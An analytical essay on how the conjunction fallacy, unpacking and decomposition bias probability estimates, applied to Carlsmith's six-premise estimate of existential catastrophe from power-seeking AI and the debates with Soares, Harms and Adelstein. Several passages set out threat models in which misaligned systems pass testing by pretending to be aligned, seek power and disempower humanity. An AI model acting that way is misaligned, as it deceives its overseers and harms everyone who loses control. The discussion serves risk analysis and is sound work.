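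Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so these percentages can't show how common the fallacy is in ordinary life. But people can overrate a conjunction without committing the fallacy. Someone who gives two independent events probabilities of 80% and 30% should give 24% to both happening. An answer of 29% is too high, but it isn't the fallacy because it is still below 30%. Beyth-Marom tested for this milder error in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, using repeated and one-off events, with and without causal links. People used different strategies in different situations, but all of them led to overestimates.

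Averaging may be one such strategy. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, consider the hypothesis that people combine probabilities by taking a weighted average, which for 80% and 30% would always give an answer above 30%. Averaging can't be the full explanation, because an average is never higher than both of the numbers that go into it. When Tversky and Kahneman described a runner hoping to run a mile in under four minutes, 48% of students thought that a fast second half together with a sub-four-minute mile was more likely than either on its own.

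### Missing branches and longer lists

Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that sort a system's possible failures into branches, to study the safety of nuclear reactors and other complex machinery. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, used trees of reasons why a car might fail to start to test whether people notice what a list leaves out. When a branch is removed, people should add its share of failures to the catch-all branch for other problems. If a person thinks that flat batteries cause 30% of failures, for instance, deleting the battery branch should add 30 percentage points to "other". But people were "quite insensitive" to what was missing.

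Readers of a published list of ways to reach a catastrophe, or of ways to survive, are therefore unlikely to make up for the missing routes on their own. A sentence admitting that the list is incomplete may not help much, since the car example included a catch-all branch and people still did not make up for the missing causes.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch to be more important when it was shown as two branches. Adding detail to the tree as a whole had only small effects. An author who splits one danger into "AI helps terrorists make a virus" and "AI helps states make a virus", but leaves the other dangers whole, may therefore make biological threats look like a larger share of the problem.

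Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built a general account of such results. In their theory people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The probability that A happens rather than B is then

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

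where s stands for support. Replacing a general description with a list of the particular ways it could happen is called unpacking, and the theory predicts that it usually increases support, because the list brings to mind possibilities that the general description didn't. Rottenstreich and Tversky (1997), in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring*, revised the theory to allow a further increase when people judge each item separately. If A is an event that can happen in two ways, A₁ and A₂, then

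s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

In an example with invented numbers, a traveller estimates the chance that her flight will be late. "Late" has a support of 3 and "on time" has 7, so she says 30%. A friend then asks whether the flight will be late because of weather, a missing crew or anything else. This is the same event, but its support rises to 4.5, so her answer becomes 4.5/11.5, or 39%. The friend then asks about each cause separately. Weather has a support of 2 against 8 for everything else, a missing crew has 1 against 9, and other causes have 2 against 8. She answers 20%, 10% and 20%, which add up to 50%, although she has learned nothing new about the flight since she said 30%.

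Support theorists call this subadditivity, meaning that the probabilities given to the parts of an event add up to more than the probability given to the whole. Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. If the friend had listed things that could go right, the traveller's estimate of a delay would have fallen. Listing routes to AI catastrophe should therefore tend to raise the estimate, and listing routes to survival should tend to lower it, even if the reader already knew of every route listed.

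In the Linda experiments, Tversky and Kahneman asked separate groups to rate how likely different statements about Linda were, on a scale from 1 to 9. "Linda is a bank teller" got an average of 3.3. Another version said she was a bank teller "whether or not" she was an active feminist. It describes exactly the same possibilities but got 3.9, so merely mentioning feminism made the job seem more likely.

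Unpacking can also lower an estimate if the listed instances are unlikely, as Sloman and colleagues (2004) found in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*. A person who hears "disease" probably thinks of the most common fatal ones. If the question instead lists a few rarer diseases and adds "or any other disease", the person may think mainly about the rare ones and give a lower number. A list of far-fetched AI disasters could likewise make catastrophe seem less likely than the single word "catastrophe" would. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues (2001) found that people's probabilities can add up to too little as well as too much. Some of their results contradict the original theory, which requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%.

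Putting numbers on the routes can also lower an estimate. Karmarkar and Kupor (2023), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some people also read a breakdown of the 58% by kind of flea, at around 8% each, and on average they rated infection as less likely than those who saw only the total. Most of them still answered near 58%, but a minority gave very low answers, perhaps because they averaged the small numbers instead of adding them. This suggests that a writer who lists ten routes to disaster at 3% each may leave some readers thinking that the total risk is about 3%.

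Probability estimates also depend on how many options people are given. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen describe how people start by dividing 100% equally among the listed options and then adjust too little, which biases their estimates towards an even split. A person who knows little about AI and has to assign probabilities to "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" would therefore be biased towards 50% for each. If the options were four kinds of catastrophe and one good outcome, the bias would be towards 20% for each option, and so 80% for catastrophe in total. With one kind of catastrophe and four kinds of good outcome, it would be towards 20% for catastrophe.

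### Judging the whole and multiplying the parts

The marble experiments can't produce the multiple-stage fallacy, because the experimenter tells participants that 90% of the marbles are red, so they can't underestimate the probability of a stage. They only have to combine the stages, and they do it badly because they rely on intuition instead of multiplying. Silver multiplied correctly, but his problem was that he had to estimate the probability of each stage himself.

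Suppose nobody knows how many of the marbles are red, and a cautious person's estimates are too close to 50%. This person says 80% when 90% of the marbles are red, and 20% when 10% are red. The table compares the two procedures for seven draws.

| Event | True chance | Judged as a whole | Worked out from the cautious estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red every time, from a bag that is 90% red | 48% | Usually too high | 21% |
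| Red at least once, from a bag that is 10% red | 52% | Often too low | 79% |

The two procedures err in opposite directions on the same event. A person could look at the first bag, feel that seven reds have a 60% chance, then estimate each draw separately, multiply, and get 21%. The true probability lies between these two figures, but only because of the numbers chosen for this example. If the person had judged each draw correctly, the product would have been exactly right and the intuitive 60% would still have been too high.

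According to Tversky and Kahneman, earlier studies generally found that people's estimates for a conjunction were higher than the product of their own estimates for the parts. They describe this as overestimating the conjunction, which is fair for marbles, where the probabilities are known. For a real event of unknown probability, the gap shows only that the person's estimates are inconsistent. The estimate for the conjunction could be right and the estimates for the parts too low. Yudkowsky could therefore accept all of these results and still argue that the products are unreliable.

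### Tests of breaking an estimate into parts

Testing which procedure works better requires people to use both on the same questions, and those questions must have known answers by the time the estimates are scored. Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) came closest to this in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability forecasts*. Their 36 participants forecast real events, estimating compound events directly and also estimating the parts, including conditional probabilities, which the researchers then combined. The combined forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, where good calibration means that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The combined forecasts were also no better at separating events that happened from events that didn't.

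Wright and colleagues expected people to have more trouble with compound events than with simple ones, but found very little difference. That removes much of the reason for dividing a question up. They also found that people whose probabilities were more coherent with one another were not reliably more accurate forecasters. But with only 36 participants, the study could have missed a modest advantage for either procedure.

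More researchers have studied the question with quantities than with probabilities. For *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and asked them to estimate ten quantities, such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. Some guessed the quantity directly, while others estimated several components, which the researchers multiplied.

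For car accidents, direct guesses were typically wrong by a factor of 93, and the multiplied estimates by a factor of less than 2. Multiplying was also much more accurate for the area of the United States and the world's wheat harvest. It made no clear difference for the other three large quantities: pairs of athletic shoes, pairs of men's trousers and the circulation of a television magazine. MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly twenty-fold improvement in accuracy across the six large quantities, but they got this figure by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them, the natural way to compare factors, gives a median improvement of about four-fold.

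Estimating components and multiplying them mostly made estimates of small quantities less accurate. Direct guesses at the number of Argentines who moved to the United States each year were wrong by a factor of about 5, while multiplied estimates were wrong by a factor of 47. People disagreed about the components as much as about the total, so the components were no easier to estimate.

MacGregor and Armstrong had predicted this pattern. They thought that people avoid extreme numbers and so guess too low when a quantity is huge, while its components are more manageable in size. They expected direct guesses to be too high for very small numbers, such as one in 10 million. If they are right, multiplying component estimates should also help with tiny probabilities, but they tested only large quantities.

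Their other condition for success is that errors in the parts should not all go in the same direction. Overestimating two components by 20% each makes the product 44% too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later review, also warns that multiplying is especially sensitive to correlated errors. If three stages are each off by about 20% in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by about 35%. If all three are 20% too high, the product is 73% too high. A direct guess that was off by 50% would be worse than the first product and better than the second. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* generalizes this comparison with a formula for the random error of a combined estimate, given the properties of its parts. But a habit of rating every stage too low would add systematic error as well.

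*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked for evidence on the specific method Silver and Carlsmith used, multiplying the probabilities of yes-or-no events. The post relies on a 2006 review of forecasting research by Lawrence and colleagues, who found few studies that compared the method with a control group. Two of those studies found that dividing up the task helped, but they concerned time series, such as separating a trend from seasonal changes. The post expressed doubt that this carries over to yes-or-no events. Readers pointed out that the evidence against multiplying was just as weak, and that the answer probably depends on the question and how one divides it. The post also proposed an experiment in which four forecasters would make 70 forecasts between them, spending twenty minutes on each and choosing at random which ones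 to break into stages. They could finish in under six hours.

### From jars and cars to AI catastrophe

Draws from a jar of marbles are independent, and anyone can calculate the correct answer. A mechanic can count the reasons cars fail to start. AI catastrophe allows no such calculation or count, so the direction of an error in a marble experiment can't be assumed to hold for someone's estimate of extinction. The size of the error can't be assumed to hold either, because the button experiment produced very different answers from the marble experiment with nearly identical odds.

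The Istanbul forecasts are a better comparison because they concerned a rare political event with no useful frequency. They are good evidence that experts' estimates for such events can depend on the description, but they don't show which description led to the more accurate estimate. The two powers did not suspend relations in 1983, which was the likely outcome at either 0.14% or 0.47%.

By MacGregor and Armstrong's conditions, multiplying stage-by-stage estimates of AI risk should help most when the true risk is extreme, but people disagree about whether it is. Someone who suspects that the risk is one in a million has a reason to distrust direct guesses, which will probably be too high. If the risk is between 5% and 50%, people have no extreme number to shy away from, and the case for multiplying is weaker.

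The stages should also be easier to judge than the whole. Some may be, such as whether companies will have strong incentives to build a certain kind of system. This is much less clear for the question of whether humanity would regain control after a serious failure.

Independent errors are the hardest condition to meet because, as AronT argued, one hunch can affect several stages. If someone is too optimistic about how easily engineers can correct AI systems, and so underestimates the probability of each of five stages by a fifth, the product is about a third of what it should be.

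## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate and the dispute over its form

Carlsmith's 5% estimate is unusually well documented for its kind. Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave a probability and a reason for each premise, listed ways his method might mislead him, and tried rewording the argument. Soares objected to both the numbers and the form of the estimate, and Carlsmith answered him point by point.

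Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Advanced capability means beating the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model is reasonably accurate about what the system could gain by getting and keeping power.

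He chose these properties because together they give a system a reason to seek power. Money, computers and influence are useful for almost any objective, and a system that understands this may try to get them even if nobody intended it to. Such a failure would differ from an ordinary accident such as contamination from a nuclear plant, which is hard to stop but isn't trying to spread.

### The premises and their probabilities

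Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true. "Aligned" here means that a system doesn't seek power in unintended ways in any situation it actually meets, though it might in others.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
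| Misaligned systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until almost everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate was 80% rather than higher because he thought that collections of specialised systems, none of them planning strategically, might do the same work as AI agents just as well. The 80% is not the chance that anyone will try to build AI agents at all.

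He expected a fully aligned system to be very hard to build, but he was much less sure of the alignment premise, which is a comparative claim. Ordinary testing should expose many misaligned systems before anyone uses them. A system could pass by pretending to be aligned, but only if being used served its goals and nobody detected the pretense. Developers would also have to consider liability, regulation and their own safety. But they might overrate their control over a very profitable system, or use it despite their doubts because a competitor would.

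Carlsmith gives 65% to the premise of a trillion dollars in damage because, if the earlier premises hold, people are probably building misaligned systems that developers, or at least the least cautious ones, are tempted to deploy. His main reason for doubt is that smaller incidents would probably come first and give people time to react. He gives only 40% to the step from there to a permanent loss of control, because a trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas and people have backed away from technologies before, as some countries did with nuclear power after accidents.

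The two figures of 40% do most of the work. If both were 80%, the total would be about 21%.

Carlsmith described all of these numbers as unstable. When he put in low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Because the premises are multiplied together, less than a twofold difference in each can produce this range: six premises at 46% each give about 1%, and six at 86% each give about 40%. His own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. This tenfold range is at least as large as many of the effects that critics attribute to the form of the question.

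In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to over 10%, without saying which premises had changed. In his replies to Soares, he said he had been thinking of raising the 40% for permanent loss of power, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment might overlap more than he had assumed. If that were the only change, he would have had to raise the 40% to about 78% for the total to reach 10%.

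### The biases he warned of, and the rewordings

Carlsmith cited Yudkowsky's post on the multiple-stage fallacy and warned that his own method was open to the same three errors: adjusting too little for the earlier premises, avoiding very high probabilities, and leaving out other routes to the conclusion.

He accepted that the last of these applied to his estimate, which made it a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI before 2070. For instance, someone might release a misaligned system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity with no strong incentive. He thought these cases might add a percentage point or two. He also left out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, or in which misaligned systems do fatal harm without seeking power.

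He also warned of the opposite error: using very few premises, or estimating the conclusion directly, can hide how many things an argument requires. A bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and some outcomes do need many conditions. Part of his caution came from a general sense that the argument describes "a very specific way things could go", and that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong. He also worried that most of the people he discussed the subject with had come to it because they were already concerned.

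In an appendix, he cut the argument to three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), alignment is much harder than building tempting but misaligned systems (35%), and misaligned systems then cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%, which he rounded to 5%. The 35% is a little higher than the 32% (80% × 40%) from the longer list because the shorter list doesn't require strong incentives.

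The 20% is slightly too low to fit the longer list. Whenever all six premises hold, these three also hold, so the three must be at least as probable as the six. But the shorter list comes to 4.6% and the longer one to 5.1%. The 20% would have to be at least 22.6% for the two to be consistent. Half a percentage point matters little in an estimate this rough, and Carlsmith was choosing round numbers, but the two versions agree only when rounded to about 5%.

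That agreement is weak evidence that the form of the argument didn't affect him, because he said he had tried to make his probabilities consistent across the versions. A coherent person should do that, but someone who has already settled on 5% can find three or twelve numbers that multiply to 5%. If the six premises had led him to a total that was too low, making the three-premise version consistent would have given it the same error. Carlsmith expected little from the exercise because he was so used to thinking in terms of the original six premises, though he found the cross-checking somewhat helpful.

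He also wrote two positive versions, which list ways for humanity to avoid the catastrophe. The shorter one gives a 35% probability that APS systems are not feasible, 65% that alignment is not much harder if they are, and 80% that misaligned systems will not cause a catastrophe if alignment is much harder. Humanity avoids the catastrophe if any of these holds, which has a probability of about 95%. But each figure is 100% minus its counterpart in the negative version, so the 95% must also be 100% minus the negative version's result. The six-part positive version works the same way.

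### What Soares's own numbers show

Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought the true figure was far higher. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he suspected that the estimate was "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy". Assigning 50% to every premise would give 1.6% with six premises and 12.5% with three. The 5% estimate lies between these figures, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%.

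This coincidence proves little, because a well-reasoned estimate could also fall between 1.6% and 12.5%. Carlsmith gave separate reasons for each of his numbers, and they range from 40% to 95%. Still, four of the six are between 40% and 65%, which is roughly what we would expect if Soares's suspicion were right.

Soares then filled in the same lists himself, and got 77% with three premises.

| Premise in the three-premise version | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's figure divided by Carlsmith's |
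|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Alignment is much harder than building tempting but misaligned systems | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| Misaligned systems then cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| All three | 4.6% | 77% | 17 |

Both men multiplied the same three premises, so the form alone can't explain the seventeenfold difference. Some of the difference may come from definitions, because Soares had a somewhat different kind of system in mind and cared less about strategic awareness. Most of it seems to come from different beliefs about AI and how people would respond to it.

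The largest disagreement is over what happens once misaligned systems are in use. Soares thought that few systems would be capable of a trillion dollars of damage without also being capable of killing everyone, so AI might skip that range and give no serious warning. Even if a warning came, he expected people to waste it, as he thought they had wasted the lessons of the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith pointed to the reaction against nuclear power after Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. He imagined an AI system that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, and expected research bans and perhaps threats of war to follow. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change minds, but thought events were unlikely to unfold in that specific way.

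Soares thinks trillion-dollar damage almost guarantees the loss of human control. If so, treating the two as separate premises adds only a chance to write down a number that is too low. Carlsmith thinks a great deal could still stop the damage from growing, which would make the split useful. Deciding whether six premises are too many therefore requires settling part of the disagreement about AI.

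Carlsmith attributed the gap to his giving more weight to good outcomes on many separate questions, including how easy alignment is, how soon and how suddenly powerful AI arrives, and whether people can correct their mistakes. He therefore had real doubts about several premises to which Soares gave more than 90%, and multiplying the probabilities together produced a large difference between their final estimates.

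When Soares filled in the six-premise list, he got 69%, down from 77% with the short list. He took the drop as a sign that he had committed the fallacy too. His individual answers support this, since he gave lower probabilities in the long list to nearly the same questions. He put the premise about strong incentives at 100%, which makes the alignment question the same in both lists, but he answered that question with 95% in the short list and 90% in the long one. He put the short list's last premise at 95%, but gave the three premises that replace it 95%, 95% and 100%, or 90% together.

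The effect was small, though. Doubling the number of premises lowered Soares's total by about a tenth, while his estimate differed from Carlsmith's by a factor of seventeen. Soares also chose the numbers quickly, to the nearest five percentage points, and had predicted that the longer list would give a lower total. The effect might be larger for someone whose answers were closer to 50%, because Soares's were so close to 100% that splitting a premise could lower them only slightly.

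### Which side gets the "and"

Soares was unimpressed by the positive versions because they list alternative ways to survive. Middling probabilities raise the total for a list of alternatives, just as they lower it for a series of premises that must all hold. He was therefore not reassured when a conjunctive 5% chance of catastrophe became a disjunctive 95% chance of survival. This criticism is correct, and Carlsmith didn't contest it. He replied in the same exchange that he had meant the positive versions mainly to counter other effects of wording.

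Soares proposed a harder test, in which someone with a conjunctive account of catastrophe also lists the things that must all go right for survival, then tries to reconcile the two accounts. His example list required time to prepare, an easy alignment problem and a competent research culture, and it gave a 22.5% chance of survival, though he said these were not his real numbers. If both lists seem fair but one implies a 5% risk of catastrophe and the other 77.5%, the person has learned that the form of the argument is affecting their answers.

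Carlsmith found the suggestion helpful but didn't accept the example, since humanity might survive without all three conditions. He thought the result depended mainly on the probability that all three were needed, which clearly shouldn't be 100%. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to all three being needed, and puts survival at 22.5% if they are and 90% if they aren't. Their overall estimate of survival is then about 56%. Soares's list leaves out the 50%, which affects the result most.

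The same objection applies, less strongly, to Carlsmith's list, which also omits ways its outcome could happen. Soares's proposal is a good test, but his example doesn't carry it out. Carlsmith said only that he would like to think about what version he could endorse. Without a list of survival conditions that both accept as necessary, the 22.5% is no evidence that the 5% is too low.

Carlsmith's main defence was that some arguments are more conjunctive than others. His example of a highly conjunctive claim was the prediction that next New Year's Day, shortly after winning the lottery, you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. That requires several unlikely events, so anyone judging it should multiply their probabilities. A good argument, he said, has as many premises as the subject requires and makes their connections easy to see. He thought the case for AI catastrophe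 had at least two premises, since powerful AI has to arrive and everyone has to die as a result, and he regarded three as close to the minimum.

Any list of conditions for catastrophe can be logically rewritten as a list of ways to survive, so whether an argument is "really conjunctive" can't depend on its wording. It is more useful to call an argument conjunctive when each condition remains doubtful even after one assumes the others. For example, a shark attack is still very unlikely even if one assumes a lottery win. By this standard, Carlsmith's last premise adds little to the conjunction because he gave it 95%, while the premise about losing control, at 40%, adds a lot. Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive and others disjunctive, but he thought that survival needs many things to go right and that Carlsmith had therefore chosen the wrong form.

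Carlsmith noticed that even with the shark prediction, if you did win the lottery just before New Year, you should start to wonder whether the person who made the prediction knows something. Soares had made a similar point about AI. If events follow the first two steps of a list that someone wrote decades earlier, that person probably had good grounds for it, and the remaining steps become more likely.

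Carlsmith's remedy was to turn the common cause into a premise, as he had suggested for Trump's skill as a campaigner. He named three possible common causes for AI: very rapid progress, general incompetence in how society responds, and Yudkowsky being right about most things. He thought the actual difficulty of alignment probably had little to do with how soon AI arrives or how well society responds. If so, the strongest link between the premises may be that the same people make predictions about all of them.

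He even sketched a two-premise argument on this basis. Powerful AI arrives by 2070, and Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI, who expect disaster if it does, are right. To use invented numbers, suppose that AI has a 65% chance of arriving, that MIRI has a 20% chance of being right, and that the risk is 95% if it is and 5% if it isn't. The total is

0.65 × (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 15%

Raising the chance that MIRI is right from 20% to 40% raises the total to 27%. This form handles the correlation properly, but estimating how likely MIRI is to be right is no easier than answering the original question, and may be harder to do calmly.

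Carlsmith's reply that few catastrophes fall outside his list was stronger. Any takeover by power-seeking AI requires the AI to exist, and includes great damage and a loss of human control. The exceptions are cases without strong incentives and cases in which alignment is easy but people get it wrong anyway, and he doubted that these made up close to half the risk. If they did make up half, his 5.1% would become 10.3%. Missing routes alone would raise his estimate to Soares's 77% only if 93% of all such catastrophes fell outside the list. Soares thought that some would, but he didn't suggest a share close to that.

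Missing routes therefore explain little of the dispute. Failing to account for the earlier premises when estimating later ones could explain more, and Carlsmith partly conceded this when he considered raising his figure for the loss of control. The exchange doesn't show how much this failure affected the original 5%, because all the numbers came from two people who already knew the argument and each other's conclusions.

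### The dispute over a 2.6% estimate

The argument resumed after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in 2025. Harms alleged that the 2.6% estimate by Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, contained all three of the errors Yudkowsky had described. Adelstein had already said that his steps were conditional. He had also argued that his case was unlike Silver's, because a Trump who won the early stages would very probably win the later ones too, whereas he thought that if ordinary alignment methods failed, something else still had a reasonable chance of working.

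Harms's most damaging criticism concerns two of Adelstein's steps. Adelstein gives ordinary training a 70% chance of success, and better methods a 70% chance if ordinary training fails, for a combined 91%. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms asks why these are separate steps, since some of the reasons are the same for both. Adelstein's hopes for better methods included training systems in varied situations and reading their written reasoning for signs of scheming, but Harms thought Adelstein had already counted these under ordinary training.

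If Adelstein had asked once instead of twice whether people would solve alignment in time, and had answered 70%, his total would have been 8.6% rather than 2.6%. He might believe the combined 91%, and he did mention newer possibilities, such as using AI systems to help with the research. But someone who wouldn't say 91% when asked directly should be suspicious of reaching it by saying 70% twice.

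One of Harms's other objections was partly mistaken. He spent much of his reply attacking reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards answers they prefer. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post pointed out that Adelstein had probably used the term as shorthand for current alignment methods in general. Harms accepted this and added a note that much of that section might therefore fail. But the correction arguably makes the double counting worse. If the first step covers every method in current use, hopes for the second step must rest on methods not yet in use.

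A smaller problem appears at the last step, where Adelstein gave a 20% chance that a superintelligent AI would be unable to defeat humanity. One of his reasons was that it might need experiments it couldn't run without attracting attention. Harms replied that by then humanity has already failed to catch the AI or shut it down, so having to work in plain sight might not stop it. Adelstein's reason clearly belongs to an earlier step, but correcting this would barely change the total. Even if the AI were certain to win, his estimate would rise only from 2.6% to 3.2%.

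Harms was less careful about a different step, where Adelstein gave a 60% chance that people would respond to a near miss by shutting dangerous systems down. Harms listed five things this would require. The AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. He quoted Adelstein's own remark that five steps at 80% each have only about a one-in-three chance of all succeeding, and called the 60% "insanely overconfident".

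This uses the multiple-stage fallacy against an optimist. People frightened enough to unite and win would be much more likely to support a lasting ban, so 80% is probably too low for the final step if it is right for the others. Harms may have intended the quotation partly as a joke, but he used it to support his conclusion. Accepting his one in three would raise Adelstein's total from 2.6% to 4.4%.

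Another commenter objected that since the argument for doom is mostly conjunctive, the argument against it must be mostly disjunctive. The inference is valid, but it doesn't refute Harms's point about the shutdown, because one of several ways to survive can itself require a long chain of events.

Harms would replace the five steps with two: people might never build superintelligent AI, and if they do, things might still turn out fine. This avoids the double counting, but Carlsmith's warning about short arguments applies to it, because a single question about whether things turn out fine combines everything Adelstein tried to separate. In this form, Adelstein's numbers imply a 2.9% chance of catastrophe from misalignment if superintelligence is built. Harms thinks anyone who puts the chance of doom below 5% in that case is overconfident or uninformed. He also says deaths from people misusing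 AI should count as doom, and by that definition Adelstein's total of just over 10% is above Harms's 5% threshold.

Adelstein defended the 2.6% in February 2026 in a debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, whose own estimate was 50%. Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026) includes a segment on the multiple-stage objection, which Shapira also calls a "Type 2 Conjunction Fallacy". Adelstein didn't convince Shapira, but they agreed that a global pause in AI development might prove necessary.

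## Estimates given stage by stage compared with direct estimates

Soares's total fell from 77% to 69% when he went from three premises to six, but he was one person answering quickly. More than thirty other people have put probabilities on Carlsmith's premises. Some were reviewers recruited by Open Philanthropy, and the rest were forecasters with strong track records. A good test of the procedure would have had each of them estimate the probability of catastrophe directly before seeing the premises, and then stage by stage, but nobody ran one. The best available evidence comes from cases where a person's overall figure differs from the product of their own answers.

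### The reviewers' figures

Twelve reviewers gave an overall probability of catastrophe by 2070. Their answers ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a ratio of almost four million. A philosopher gave the lowest answer, assigning 0.1% to the premise that alignment would be much harder than building tempting but misaligned systems, and 0.5% to the premise that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of control. With Carlsmith's 40% for each of these premises, the philosopher's total would have been 0.7%. A tendency to answer near 50% can't explain a total as low as the philosopher's, because six answers of 50% multiply to 1.6%.

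The table gives the other eleven reviewers' answers in Carlsmith's order: feasibility, incentives, alignment difficulty, trillion-dollar damage, loss of control, and whether that loss is an existential catastrophe.

| Reviewer | Answers on the six premises (%) | Product | Overall figure given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reviewer A | over 99, 50, no answer, over 80, far below 1, far below 0.1 | – | below 0.001% |
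| Garfinkel | 30, 80, 15, 50, 30, 75 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25, 80, 40, 65, 20, 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10, 80, 30, 95, 75, no answer | 1.7% (five premises) | 2% |
| Anonymous reviewer B | 90, 50, 80, 10, 90, 70 | 2.3% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55, 80, 50, 40, 50, 80 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65, 50, 70, 63, 64, 98 | 9.0% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75, 65, 65, 80, 50, 90 | 11.4% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65, 90, 75, 90, 80, 95 | 30% | 30% |
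| Kokotajlo | 77, 90, 75, 90, 95, 98 | 44% | 65% |
| Soares | 85, 95, 95 (three-premise version) | 77% | over 77% |

Nine of the twelve overall figures equal or nearly equal the reviewer's own answers multiplied together. Eli Lifland wrote out the multiplication in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. These figures can't test the method, because the reviewers seem to have used it to get them. Soares's "over 77%" differs slightly from the product of his answers. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he said the product seemed a bit too low, partly because some catastrophes wouldn't satisfy all three premises.

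The clear exception is Daniel Kokotajlo, whose answers multiply to 44% but who gave an overall estimate of 65%. In a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, a post that collected the reviews, he attributed the difference to "reasons relating to the multiple-stage fallacy". A modest change in each answer would close the gap. If we keep his 77% for feasibility, the other five premises would have to average 97% to give 65% overall, and his answers to them averaged 89%.

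This is weak evidence that multiplying had lowered Kokotajlo's estimate, because he already knew the theory that multiplying lowers estimates and corrected for it. Part of his 65% may also cover catastrophes that don't satisfy all six premises. Lifland estimated the two separately, giving 30% for the six premises and 35–40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI.

On the review form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Ben Garfinkel gave no separate direct estimate and reported only that his stage-by-stage answers implied 0.4%. Later, in the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he said he would have predicted "closer to a couple percent". He thought the long list of premises might have biased him downward, even if the argument does need many things to be true. Carlsmith replied that he was also sympathetic to that possibility.

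Garfinkel had particular trouble with the stage about trillion-dollar damage, which he found hard to picture because it could mean a financial crash, a pandemic or a bad economic policy. He would rather have estimated permanent loss of control directly. He gave the two stages 50% and 30%, or 15% together. Merging them would probably not have been enough to bring the product up to his direct estimate of a "couple percent". To reach 2% with his other answers unchanged, he would have had to put the merged stage at 74%. Either he had underrated several stages, or his direct estimate was a loose guess that he would have revised after more thought. He recalled that estimate only after seeing the product, so it's hard to tell which.

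Lifland suspected a different source of bias. The premises lead readers to ask whether a particular AI system, or set of systems, will disempower humanity. He thought they should ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in which no developer anywhere will deploy such a system. If, hypothetically, twenty developers each had an independent 10% chance of deploying one, a reader who pictured a typical developer might write down 10%, although the chance that at least one would deploy it is 88%. Unlike the errors Yudkowsky described, this one can occur within a single stage, and adjusting for earlier stages won't fix it. Carlsmith agreed that his report could have stressed the need to reach a state in which no one will deploy such a system.

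### The Good Judgment study

Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for a review by superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. Twenty-one of them, including ten whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, first answered the questions alone. They then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added their judgments, and everyone could update their answers one last time in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results beside his own estimates in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

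| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median of the 21 working alone | Final median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment is much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Permanent loss of control | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
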